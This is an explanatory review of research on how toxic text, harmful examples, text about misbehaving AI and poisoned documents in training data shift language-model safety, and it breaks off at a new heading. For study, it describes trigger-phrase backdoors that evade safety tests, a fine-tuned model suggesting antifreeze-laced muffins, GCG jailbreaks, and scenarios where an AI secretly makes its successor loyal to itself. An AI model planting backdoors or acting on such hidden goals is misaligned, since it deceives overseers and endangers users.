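# Predicting How Small Shares of Undesirable Training Data Change a Model's Safety Behavior

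## What is being predicted, and from what evidence?

A large language model learns from text that people wrote, including some its developers would not want it to imitate, such as insults, lies, dangerous instructions and stories about machines that turn on their makers. Such text is undesirable data, and it usually makes up a few percent of the total in the long first stage of training. Developers can remove it, leave it in or add more, and the choice can change how safely the finished model behaves. The surest way to learn the effect is to train the model and test it, but this takes so much computing time that researchers want to predict the effect instead. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), one run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model that was small by current standards.

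A developer who scans a new corpus of web pages will ordinarily find that a small part of it is toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label pages from three widely used web datasets and estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of the material was toxic. Removing such material seems cautious, and developers commonly remove some of it. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual and other harmful content before training, then running a separate round of safety training.

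Removing undesirable data has drawbacks, though. When annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) considered what models would lose if developers deleted certain sentences, one wanted to keep a description of how to scrape a wart to see the blood clots inside it, for the sake of people who have warts. Removing toxic text also makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a plausible reason: toxic writing mostly uses ordinary words, so a model that has seen those words but never seen them used abusively has little basis for recognizing abuse. Filters also miss some toxic text and remove some harmless text. On expert-labeled pages, the classifier of Mendu and colleagues caught 79% of the toxic ones, and 13% of the pages it flagged were not toxic.

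### Where undesirable data enters

Models are trained in stages of very different sizes, and those of Tice and colleagues are a typical example. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer documents, higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions. Post-training then turned this text predictor, called the base model, into an assistant. It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and ended with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Large developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

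Undesirable pretraining text mostly comes in with the web crawl, and some people plant it there deliberately. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for text from tools that serve defective pages to AI companies' crawlers, and found one such page among more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus. Developers select midtraining text more strictly, but much of it still comes from the web. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors or from customers who upload their own examples, and either group can introduce wrong answers through carelessness or malice.

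Later training stages also change the behavior that earlier stages produced, sometimes for the worse, so a prediction about a base model may not hold for the finished product. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, fine-tuned each of its models on images that all four of its automated judges rated safe. The rate of unsafe output rose for every model.

### Kinds of undesirable data

The most familiar kind is toxic text, such as hate, harassment, graphic sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. Mendu and colleagues distinguish it from text that only discusses a harmful topic, such as a page on suicide prevention. The distinction matters because these topical pages are more common than toxic ones, at 3.4% to 10.6% of the datasets, and a keyword filter will delete both.

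Harmful compliance examples show an assistant carrying out a request it should refuse. They do harm mainly in fine-tuning, when the model is learning how to respond.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. The obviously incorrect answers were often cartoonish, for example telling a person never to see a doctor. The subtly incorrect answers could be harder to spot because they had more technical detail and read like competent advice. Fine-tuning on them did slightly more harm than fine-tuning on the obvious ones.

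Text about misbehaving AI includes science fiction, news stories and a good deal of AI safety research. It contains no abuse or bad instructions, but the worry is that a model that learns from it how "an AI" behaves will behave that way itself. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues built to catch discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human minds flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data.

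Text with a hidden trigger comes from an attacker. In the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), each planted document began with normal prose, continued with a fixed trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The resulting model wrote gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise, so a safety test that never used the phrase would not detect the gibberish.

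### Emergent misalignment

A result from early 2025 showed that the effect of a dataset can be hard to guess from its subject. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and several colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that was not labeled as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did.

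Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of undesirable data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that two control datasets, secure code and insecure code framed as educational material, did not produce it. A predictor that only counts security holes would therefore wrongly predict misalignment from the educational dataset.

### Share and count

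The amount of undesirable data in a training set can be measured as a share or a count. The share is the proportion of the set that is undesirable, measured by tokens in pretraining and usually by examples in fine-tuning. The count is the absolute number of undesirable documents or examples.

The share of undesirable data and the amount of it can diverge widely. One percent of a 500-billion-token pretraining corpus is 5 billion tokens. Ten percent of a 6,000-example fine-tuning set is 600 examples, which even at a generous 1,000 tokens each is 600,000 tokens, less than one eight-thousandth as much text. The same amount can also be very different shares. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, a more than twentyfold difference, and the attack worked on both.

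A developer who doubles a corpus by adding clean text halves the share of undesirable examples but leaves their count unchanged. This dilution helps if the model's behavior depends on the share, but not if it depends on the count.

Experiments also differ in what they hold fixed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean text constant and added toxic text, so their corpora grew. Wang and colleagues held the total at 6,000 examples, so each bad example replaced a good one. An effect in their experiment might therefore come partly from having fewer good examples.

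### What researchers measure

"Safety behavior" is shorthand for several measurements. Four are common.

A toxicity score comes from a classifier run on the model's output. The most widely used classifier, Google's Perspective API, returns the probability that a text is toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) points out that this probability doesn't measure severity, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5.

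The rate of compliance with harmful requests is the proportion of dangerous questions that a model answers instead of refusing. Only some judges also check whether the answer would help a criminal. StrongREJECT, a common test, combines whether the model refused with how convincing and specific its answer was. The refusal judge in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives full marks to any direct answer, harmful or harmless.

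The misalignment rate is the proportion of answers or choices on a stated set of prompts that a judge or answer key marks as misaligned. The judge is usually another language model, and the rate depends heavily on how the judging is done. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers under different judges and cut-off rules and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on two sets of harmless but odd data, unpopular aesthetic tastes and scatological humor, and measured misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5%. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to undesirable data, unless the study also reports the rate for the same model after harmless fine-tuning, scored by the same judge.

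Multiple-choice propensity is the easiest of the four to measure and the furthest from real use. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action, and recorded how often a model picked the misaligned one. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 45% does not mean the model would misbehave in 45% of real situations. The questions are useful for testing small base models that cannot yet hold a conversation, but they test only which action a model picks, not whether it would carry that action out.

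These measures often don't move together. The insecure-code model refused to give a napalm recipe, so it could have passed a compliance test. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to stop refusing would answer dangerous questions, but they gave malicious answers to innocent ones much less often than the insecure-code model did. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found that GPT-4o's coding improved steadily as the proportion of correct code in its fine-tuning data rose, while its moral alignment score hardly changed.

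The usual misalignment rate gives a fair idea of how much fine-tuning has changed a model, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will now do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 104 fine-tuned models on eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They scored each change on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. The misalignment rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change. But among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, most often deception.

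### Four dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots the measured behavior of trained models against the share of their training data that is undesirable. What the developer should do depends on the curve's shape.

If harm is proportional to the share of undesirable data, each additional percentage point adds the same amount of harm. Halving the share halves the added harm, and the developer should keep filtering until removing another page is no longer worth it. In the 2021 detoxification study, stronger filters tended to produce less toxic models, which roughly fits this pattern but doesn't show that the relationship is linear.

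A saturating curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because a little undesirable data does nearly all the damage. In that case, partial cleaning is close to useless. A filter that misses a fifth of the toxic pages might barely reduce the damage, and the money would be better spent on correcting the model afterwards.

With a threshold, behavior shows no visible change until the share of undesirable data reaches some level, then changes quickly. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in their 6,000-example mixtures. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to reach 75%. A developer would want to stay below the threshold by a safe margin and could stop cleaning there. But these two thresholds differ by a factor of three for the same model, so it is not safe to apply a threshold measured on one dataset to another.

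A nonmonotonic curve changes direction. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, toxicity after a detoxifying step fell as the share of toxic pretraining text rose to about 10%, then climbed again. On a curve like this, the best share is somewhere in the middle. This shape is the easiest to miss because an experiment that compares only two shares can't show a change of direction, and the line between its two results may slope the wrong way.

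These curves don't have to start at zero. The image generators in *No Safe Dose* still produced unsafe pictures when their training data contained none that the filter classed as unsafe, and filtering can't reduce unsafe output below that level.

Telling the shapes apart requires training models at several shares of undesirable data, with several runs at each share from different seeds, the random starting points of training. Almost nobody can afford this in pretraining. Tice and colleagues could not repeat their runs with different seeds.

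### Explaining, removing and forecasting

"Predicting the effect of data" can refer to three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Researchers explain a result after training, when the model has misbehaved and they look for the training examples responsible. Methods that score training examples by their influence on the model's behavior are called data attribution.

Predicting the effect of removing data is a harder test, because an example can resemble the bad behavior without being necessary for it, since other examples may teach the same thing. Checking such a prediction requires retraining without the data and comparing the result with a proper control. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this on a small scale. Removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic reduced the model's social bias and slightly hurt its performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic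 sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the reduction in bias depended partly on the toxicity of the removed text.

Forecasting happens before training, when there is no finished model to examine. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as giving a probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will meaningfully increase a particular failure, such as deception. The developer with the toxic corpus needs this kind of prediction, the only one of the three that can save them from paying for a bad training run.

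Three kinds of predictor are available. A data-mixture law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from the proportions of its data sources. An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. It uses gradients, the quantities that training computes to adjust a model. In a dataset forecast, a judge, usually another language model, reads the data before training and estimates how likely training on it is to cause each failure.

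## Can toxic text in pretraining make the finished model less toxic?

Base models tend to imitate toxic pretraining text, so more of it usually produces a more toxic base model. The amount of toxic text is a less reliable predictor of how toxic the finished model will be, because post-training removes some behaviors more easily than others, and the pretraining text may affect how easily it can remove a given behavior.

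### Filtering and the base model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the largest early test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), changing one property of the training text at a time. To vary toxicity, they scored documents with the Perspective API and deleted those above a cut-off.

On C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the English-language web, a cut-off of 0.95 removed 2.3% of the data and made no difference to toxic output. A cut-off of 0.7 removed 14% and reduced toxic output by 24%. The strictest, 0.3, removed 39% and reduced it by 52%. When the researchers instead removed the least toxic 8% of C4, toxic output rose by 16%.

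The strictest filter made the model 5.2% worse at recognizing toxic text, even after fine-tuning on that task, and 2.7% worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Removing the least toxic text instead produced the model that was best at recognizing toxicity. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the smaller corpus may explain part of the loss in question answering.

Their results with quality filters were harder to predict. These filters, which keep text that resembles books and Wikipedia, raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. But this doesn't explain why a filter that removed the highest-quality text also raised toxic output by about 10%.

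All of these toxicity figures describe base models, which few people now use directly.

### The OLMo-1B sweep

Li and colleagues measured toxicity before and after treatment. They pretrained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which implies that the top share was closer to 22% than 25%.

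At each share, the researchers trained two models from different seeds. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, about a hundredth of the computing time Tice and colleagues needed for one of theirs, which made this kind of sweep feasible.

Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. Toxigen contains statements, some of them hateful, about 13 demographic groups. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences meant to draw toxic endings from GPT-2, an older model. The Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

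Without treatment, the models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%, which is consistent with the earlier filtering results. At a 10% share, the model scored 49.5 on Toxigen, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on C4. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it scored 46.1, compared with 31.2.

After SFT or DPO, the order reversed, and the models with some 4chan text in pretraining were less toxic than the model with none. The table gives their scores and their loss on ordinary web text, which shows whether their general language ability suffered. Lower is better in every column.

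| 4chan share | SFT: Toxigen | SFT: Real Toxicity Prompts | SFT: loss | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

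The DPO result is the strongest evidence in the study. When toxic text made up 10% of the pretraining data, the model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts was less than half the clean model's, with almost no increase in loss. Both DPO scores were worse at 20% than at 10%.

The SFT effect was much smaller, a drop of 1.8 points on Toxigen and 2.2 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Even so, the model with 10% 4chan text was 8 points more toxic than the clean one on Toxigen before fine-tuning and slightly less toxic afterward. The fine-tuning sets contained general instructions and coding problems, and the DPO set contained general preferences. None of them targeted toxicity in particular.

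### Steering and its cost

Activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes, produced the lowest toxicity scores. OLMo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that pass information between words. For each head, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only the head's activations (the numbers it computes). A good probe identifies a direction in which the activations move when text is toxic. For the 30 heads with the best probes, steering then shifts the activations in the opposite direction by a weak, medium or strong amount.

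Li and colleagues compared this with a prompt that simply asked for respectful, unbiased output.

| Treatment | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
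| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At every strength, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%. Beyond that it climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

Comparing the two models at equal steering strength makes the one trained with 4chan text look better than it is, because strong steering also damaged it more. A loss of 3.23 means the model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely tokens, up from 14 before steering.

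Comparing the models at about equal loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 8.2 on Toxigen. The clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.8, at a loss of 2.88, so the 4chan model was still much less toxic on this test. But it had no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scored 14.3 and the clean model scored 13.3 at the same settings. One possible reason is that the researchers trained their toxicity probes on Toxigen text. If the steering used the same probes, it would naturally work best on Toxigen.

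They also tested resistance to GCG, an automated attack that searches for a prompt that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test used only 200 requests, so this 7.5-point gap could be due to chance.

### Why more examples might help

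The proposed explanation starts from the view, held by many researchers, that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medical vocabulary, pushing the model away from toxicity will also damage its medical writing. Li and colleagues suggest that a feature overlaps more with others when it is rare in the training data, and that adding examples of it reduces the overlap.

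They call the overlap entanglement. If each feature *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ, an arrow of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With the absolute value, opposite arrows also count as fully entangled, because moving the model along one always moves it along the other.

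When *N* features share *M* dimensions and *N* is larger than *M*, they can't all be at right angles. A result from signal theory, the Welch bound, gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

For three features in two dimensions, the bound is √(1/4), or 0.5, which the features reach when their lines are 60 degrees apart. A single feature can go below the bound if the others go above it. If two of the three lines move closer together, the third can be nearly at right angles to both. The explanation works only if something similar happens to toxicity.

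The researchers tested the idea on a tiny language model with a four-dimensional internal state. Its training data came from three random processes, each of which produced four distinct sequences, making 12 features. For 12 features in four dimensions, the lower bound on entanglement is √(8/44), or about 0.43. One process supplied less data than the other two. The researchers varied how much less and trained ten models from different seeds at each setting. Features from the two common processes had an entanglement of around 0.8, well above the bound. Features from the rare process were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that level as the amount of data from that process increased.

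The evidence in OLMo-1B is less direct. The researchers trained probes on 8,960 Toxigen texts and compared the clean model with the one trained on the most 4chan text. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 4chan model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of its heads reached high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model.

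This shows that toxicity was easier to detect in the 4chan model, but the researchers did not measure whether the toxicity direction overlapped less with other concepts in OLMo-1B. Crowding should also be milder in a larger model. As the number of features grows, the bound approaches 1/√*M*, which is only about 0.03 for OLMo-1B's 1,024 dimensions.

The steering losses fit the explanation badly. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering against it should raise the loss less. Instead, medium and strong steering raised that model's loss about twice as much as the clean model's. This result needs explaining, but it isn't decisive because the same nominal strength may have pushed one model harder than the other.

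The toy experiment also doesn't explain why toxicity rises at higher shares, since it stopped when the rare features were as common as the rest. Perhaps 4chan text both adds toxicity and makes it easier to remove, and the second effect levels off first. Li and colleagues left the exact relationship to future work. Until that relationship is known, the mechanism gives us a reason to expect some benefit from toxic text, but we can't predict where the benefit ends.

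### How far to trust the sweep

The largest weakness is that the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 28% more. The researchers reported a comparison at equal numbers of tokens for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but not for toxicity. MMLU accuracy in that comparison ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, and guessing would give 25%. Extra training is unlikely to explain why toxicity rose again at higher shares of 4chan text, but it could explain part of the initial improvement.

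The toxic text also came from only one forum, 4chan. Its posts differ from ordinary web pages in length, slang and subject as well as toxicity, so a model trained on many of them may learn to recognize the forum as much as the abuse. A good control would be the same posts with the abuse removed. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a similar dataset, for which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote 100,000 pairs of posts from the same board to remove the toxicity and keep any useful facts. Nobody seems to have repeated the OLMo-1B sweep with such text.

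The true share of toxic text at "0%", where the model is trained on C4 alone, is also unknown. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its usual blocklist of obscene words, and about 24% of it scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The blocklist removes some of that material, but C4 still contains some toxic text.

Two seeds per share are probably enough to establish a 17-point drop, like the one with DPO on Real Toxicity Prompts. They are too few to show whether SFT scores turn upward after 15%, where the change is less than one point, or whether the best share for DPO is 10% or 15%.

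Li and colleagues warn that 10% was the best share for their small model and corpus, and that developers should find their own by experiment. No one appears to have published a replication at a larger scale. Post-training has also become more elaborate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training a separate model for safety, with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then combining what it had learned with the abilities of a more general model. Existing experiments don't show whether post-training this thorough would remove toxicity equally well whatever the pretraining text, or would benefit even more from a model that represents toxicity clearly.

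### Deleting, rewriting and labeling

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) also found that deleting harmful text could make a model less safe, although it measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxicity. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness, with 0 the safest, and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. After safety tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school math problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken refusals. After that, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text that scored 0.

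Rewriting harmful text worked better than deleting it. Adding moderately harmful text that a language model had rewritten in an educational style reduced compliance to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which a speaker refuses harmful requests brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%.

This work seems to be weaker evidence that toxic text makes models safer than Tice and colleagues suggest when they cite it. Only the comparison between unfiltered and score-0 text tests raw harmful text, and the difference was just five points. The larger gains came from text that discussed harmful subjects but was not itself harmful. Tice and colleagues' own models improved more from added text about well-behaved AI than from filtering.

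Another way to keep such text is to label it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special tag into unsafe passages during pretraining, on top of the other additions, and compliance after the math fine-tuning fell to about 8%. When the tag appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. Li and colleagues tried an older method that labels each training text as toxic or non-toxic. The resulting model scored well on Toxigen (19.0), but its score on Real Toxicity Prompts (30.1) was hardly better than that of the untreated clean model.

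*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of whether pretraining text affects later safety training. The researchers took a partly trained OLMo model of about a billion parameters and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those replies.

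After identical SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then reduced refusals in both, by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the other. The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds. Math, educational text and prose about how AI should behave gave little or no protection.

A developer who tested these models only after SFT would have judged them equivalent. The safety text protected refusals only when it came at the end of pretraining. The effect almost vanished when the added text was a few hundredths of a percent of the text the model had already been trained on. Lu and colleagues did not train a copy on harmful text without the critiques, so their experiment can't show that harmful text helps by itself.

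DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset made the OLMo-1B models pretrained with 4chan text much less toxic, but here DPO on the same dataset made every model more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Toxic language and dangerous knowledge

In an artificial setting, rewriting harmful text worked less well than deleting it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a small medical world in which the only harmful sentences named an injury and then a drug that would cause it. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the text about this world, trained them to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them.

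When the researchers deleted the harmful sentences, the models still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attempts where the attacker wrote the first words of the reply, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. The models could apparently infer the missing facts by reversing ordinary statements about side effects. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0% before fine-tuning and 62.0% after. Deleting every mention of an injury brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

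The two results on rewriting may differ because the texts do harm in different ways. A poisoner can still learn which drug to use from a warning that the drug causes heart failure. An abusive sentence does harm mainly through how it addresses or describes people, and a rewrite can remove that.

Filtering has worked better against dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, and the resulting models lacked knowledge of the subject even after attempts to tamper with them. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, and left its useful abilities intact.

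*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared two ways of removing a subject from training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Document-level filtering deletes whole pages, while token-level filtering removes only the relevant words and phrases. Token-level filtering was far more effective in models of 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for the document-filtered model.

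The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere, which suggests that a model doesn't have to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model did badly, as it would if such knowledge were necessary, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

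These results are consistent with the OLMo-1B sweep because a model can refuse medical questions just by reacting to words it has rarely or never seen, whereas abuse mostly uses familiar words. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse to discuss one but not the other.

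## Does pretraining text about misbehaving AI carry through to the finished model?

Text about misbehaving AI may affect a model's behavior more directly than abusive text does, because developers eventually tell the model that it is an AI assistant, and it can then take the text as a description of its own role. Researchers fear that models will misbehave as a result, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

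### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of this idea. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the training material about AI. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed the documents that their blocklist flagged and repeated other pages to replace them. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. The synthetic documents showed an AI misbehaving for one of these models and behaving well for the other.

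Language models wrote the documents in styles such as news stories, research papers and science fiction. Each document puts an AI in a situation from the multiple-choice test and explains why it chose one action over the other. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each type for each of 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. They generated none for another 1,503 questions based on textbook chapters. The article questions therefore test behavior in situations much like those in the documents, while the textbook questions test whether the effect spreads to other situations.

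Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions. Filtering reduced these rates to 31% and 22%. Adding misaligned documents raised the rate to 51% on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions. Adding aligned documents cut the rates to 9% and 6%.

The misaligned documents had a small effect in the situations they described and none elsewhere. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so much material on dangerous AI that another 1% changes little. The benefit of filtering is consistent with this, but the blocklist removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

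Aligned documents worked much better than filtering, even though many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned action before rejecting it. The form of the documents seems to matter, since Tice and colleagues also tried fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and it helped much less. The stories were less similar to the test questions, and much of their text was plot and scenery. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

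### The reversal after post-training

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after these two steps, including models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. The finished models were tested without a system prompt, the standing instruction that developers put before a conversation.

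| Change to the training text | Base model: article | Base model: textbook | Finished model: article | Finished model: textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned text after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
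| Aligned text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned text in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned text after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The model that saw extra misaligned text throughout training ended up safer than the unfiltered model on the article questions (27% against 35%). A system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless widened the gap (21% against 34%).

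Late misaligned text had the opposite effect. The "midtraining only" model received 500 million tokens of it, less than a tenth of what the "throughout" model received, and finished at 45%. The "after midtraining" model received the same 500 million tokens as part of an extra billion tokens of training at the end, and finished at 46%. Both were about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model. A developer who predicted safety from the share of misaligned text in the whole corpus would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

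Tice and colleagues suggest that the reversal happens because early exposure makes the bad behavior easier for post-training to target, the same explanation Li and colleagues proposed for toxic text. They did not test this, but their results partly fit it. Post-training lowered the article rate by 22 to 28 points in all three models that had seen extra misaligned text, and by only 10 in the unfiltered one. However, this difference could also arise because a model that starts with a higher rate has more room to drop.

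An effect on post-training can't be the whole explanation, because part of the difference existed before post-training. The "throughout" and "midtraining only" models received the same midtraining data. The "throughout" model had also been trained on 5 billion tokens of misaligned text in pretraining, but its rate after midtraining was 51%, compared with 67% for the "midtraining only" model. Its rate fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about 8 billion tokens, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop and saw no obvious error in their setup. The models were also first trained on multiple-choice questions during midtraining, so part of the drop may come from learning the format.

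Chance is another possible explanation, since the researchers trained each model only once. Their error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across training runs. The unfiltered model is also an imperfect baseline for the reversal, because its pretraining came from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*, and it had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The test presents every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. This tendency pushes a model's score toward 50% and may have made the unfiltered model look worse than it was.

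The lasting harm from late misaligned text is better established. The models trained on it started from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) as the unfiltered model, so differences between pretraining runs can't explain their higher rates.

The mild post-training also limits these results. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the models with aligned text got worse after post-training, but they didn't test that either. Olmo 3 7B, an open model of similar size with its developers' full post-training, scored 15% on the article questions without being trained on any of these synthetic documents. Its pretraining was different too, but its score suggests that better post-training might achieve much of what the aligned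 documents did.

### Reinforcement learning and realistic tests

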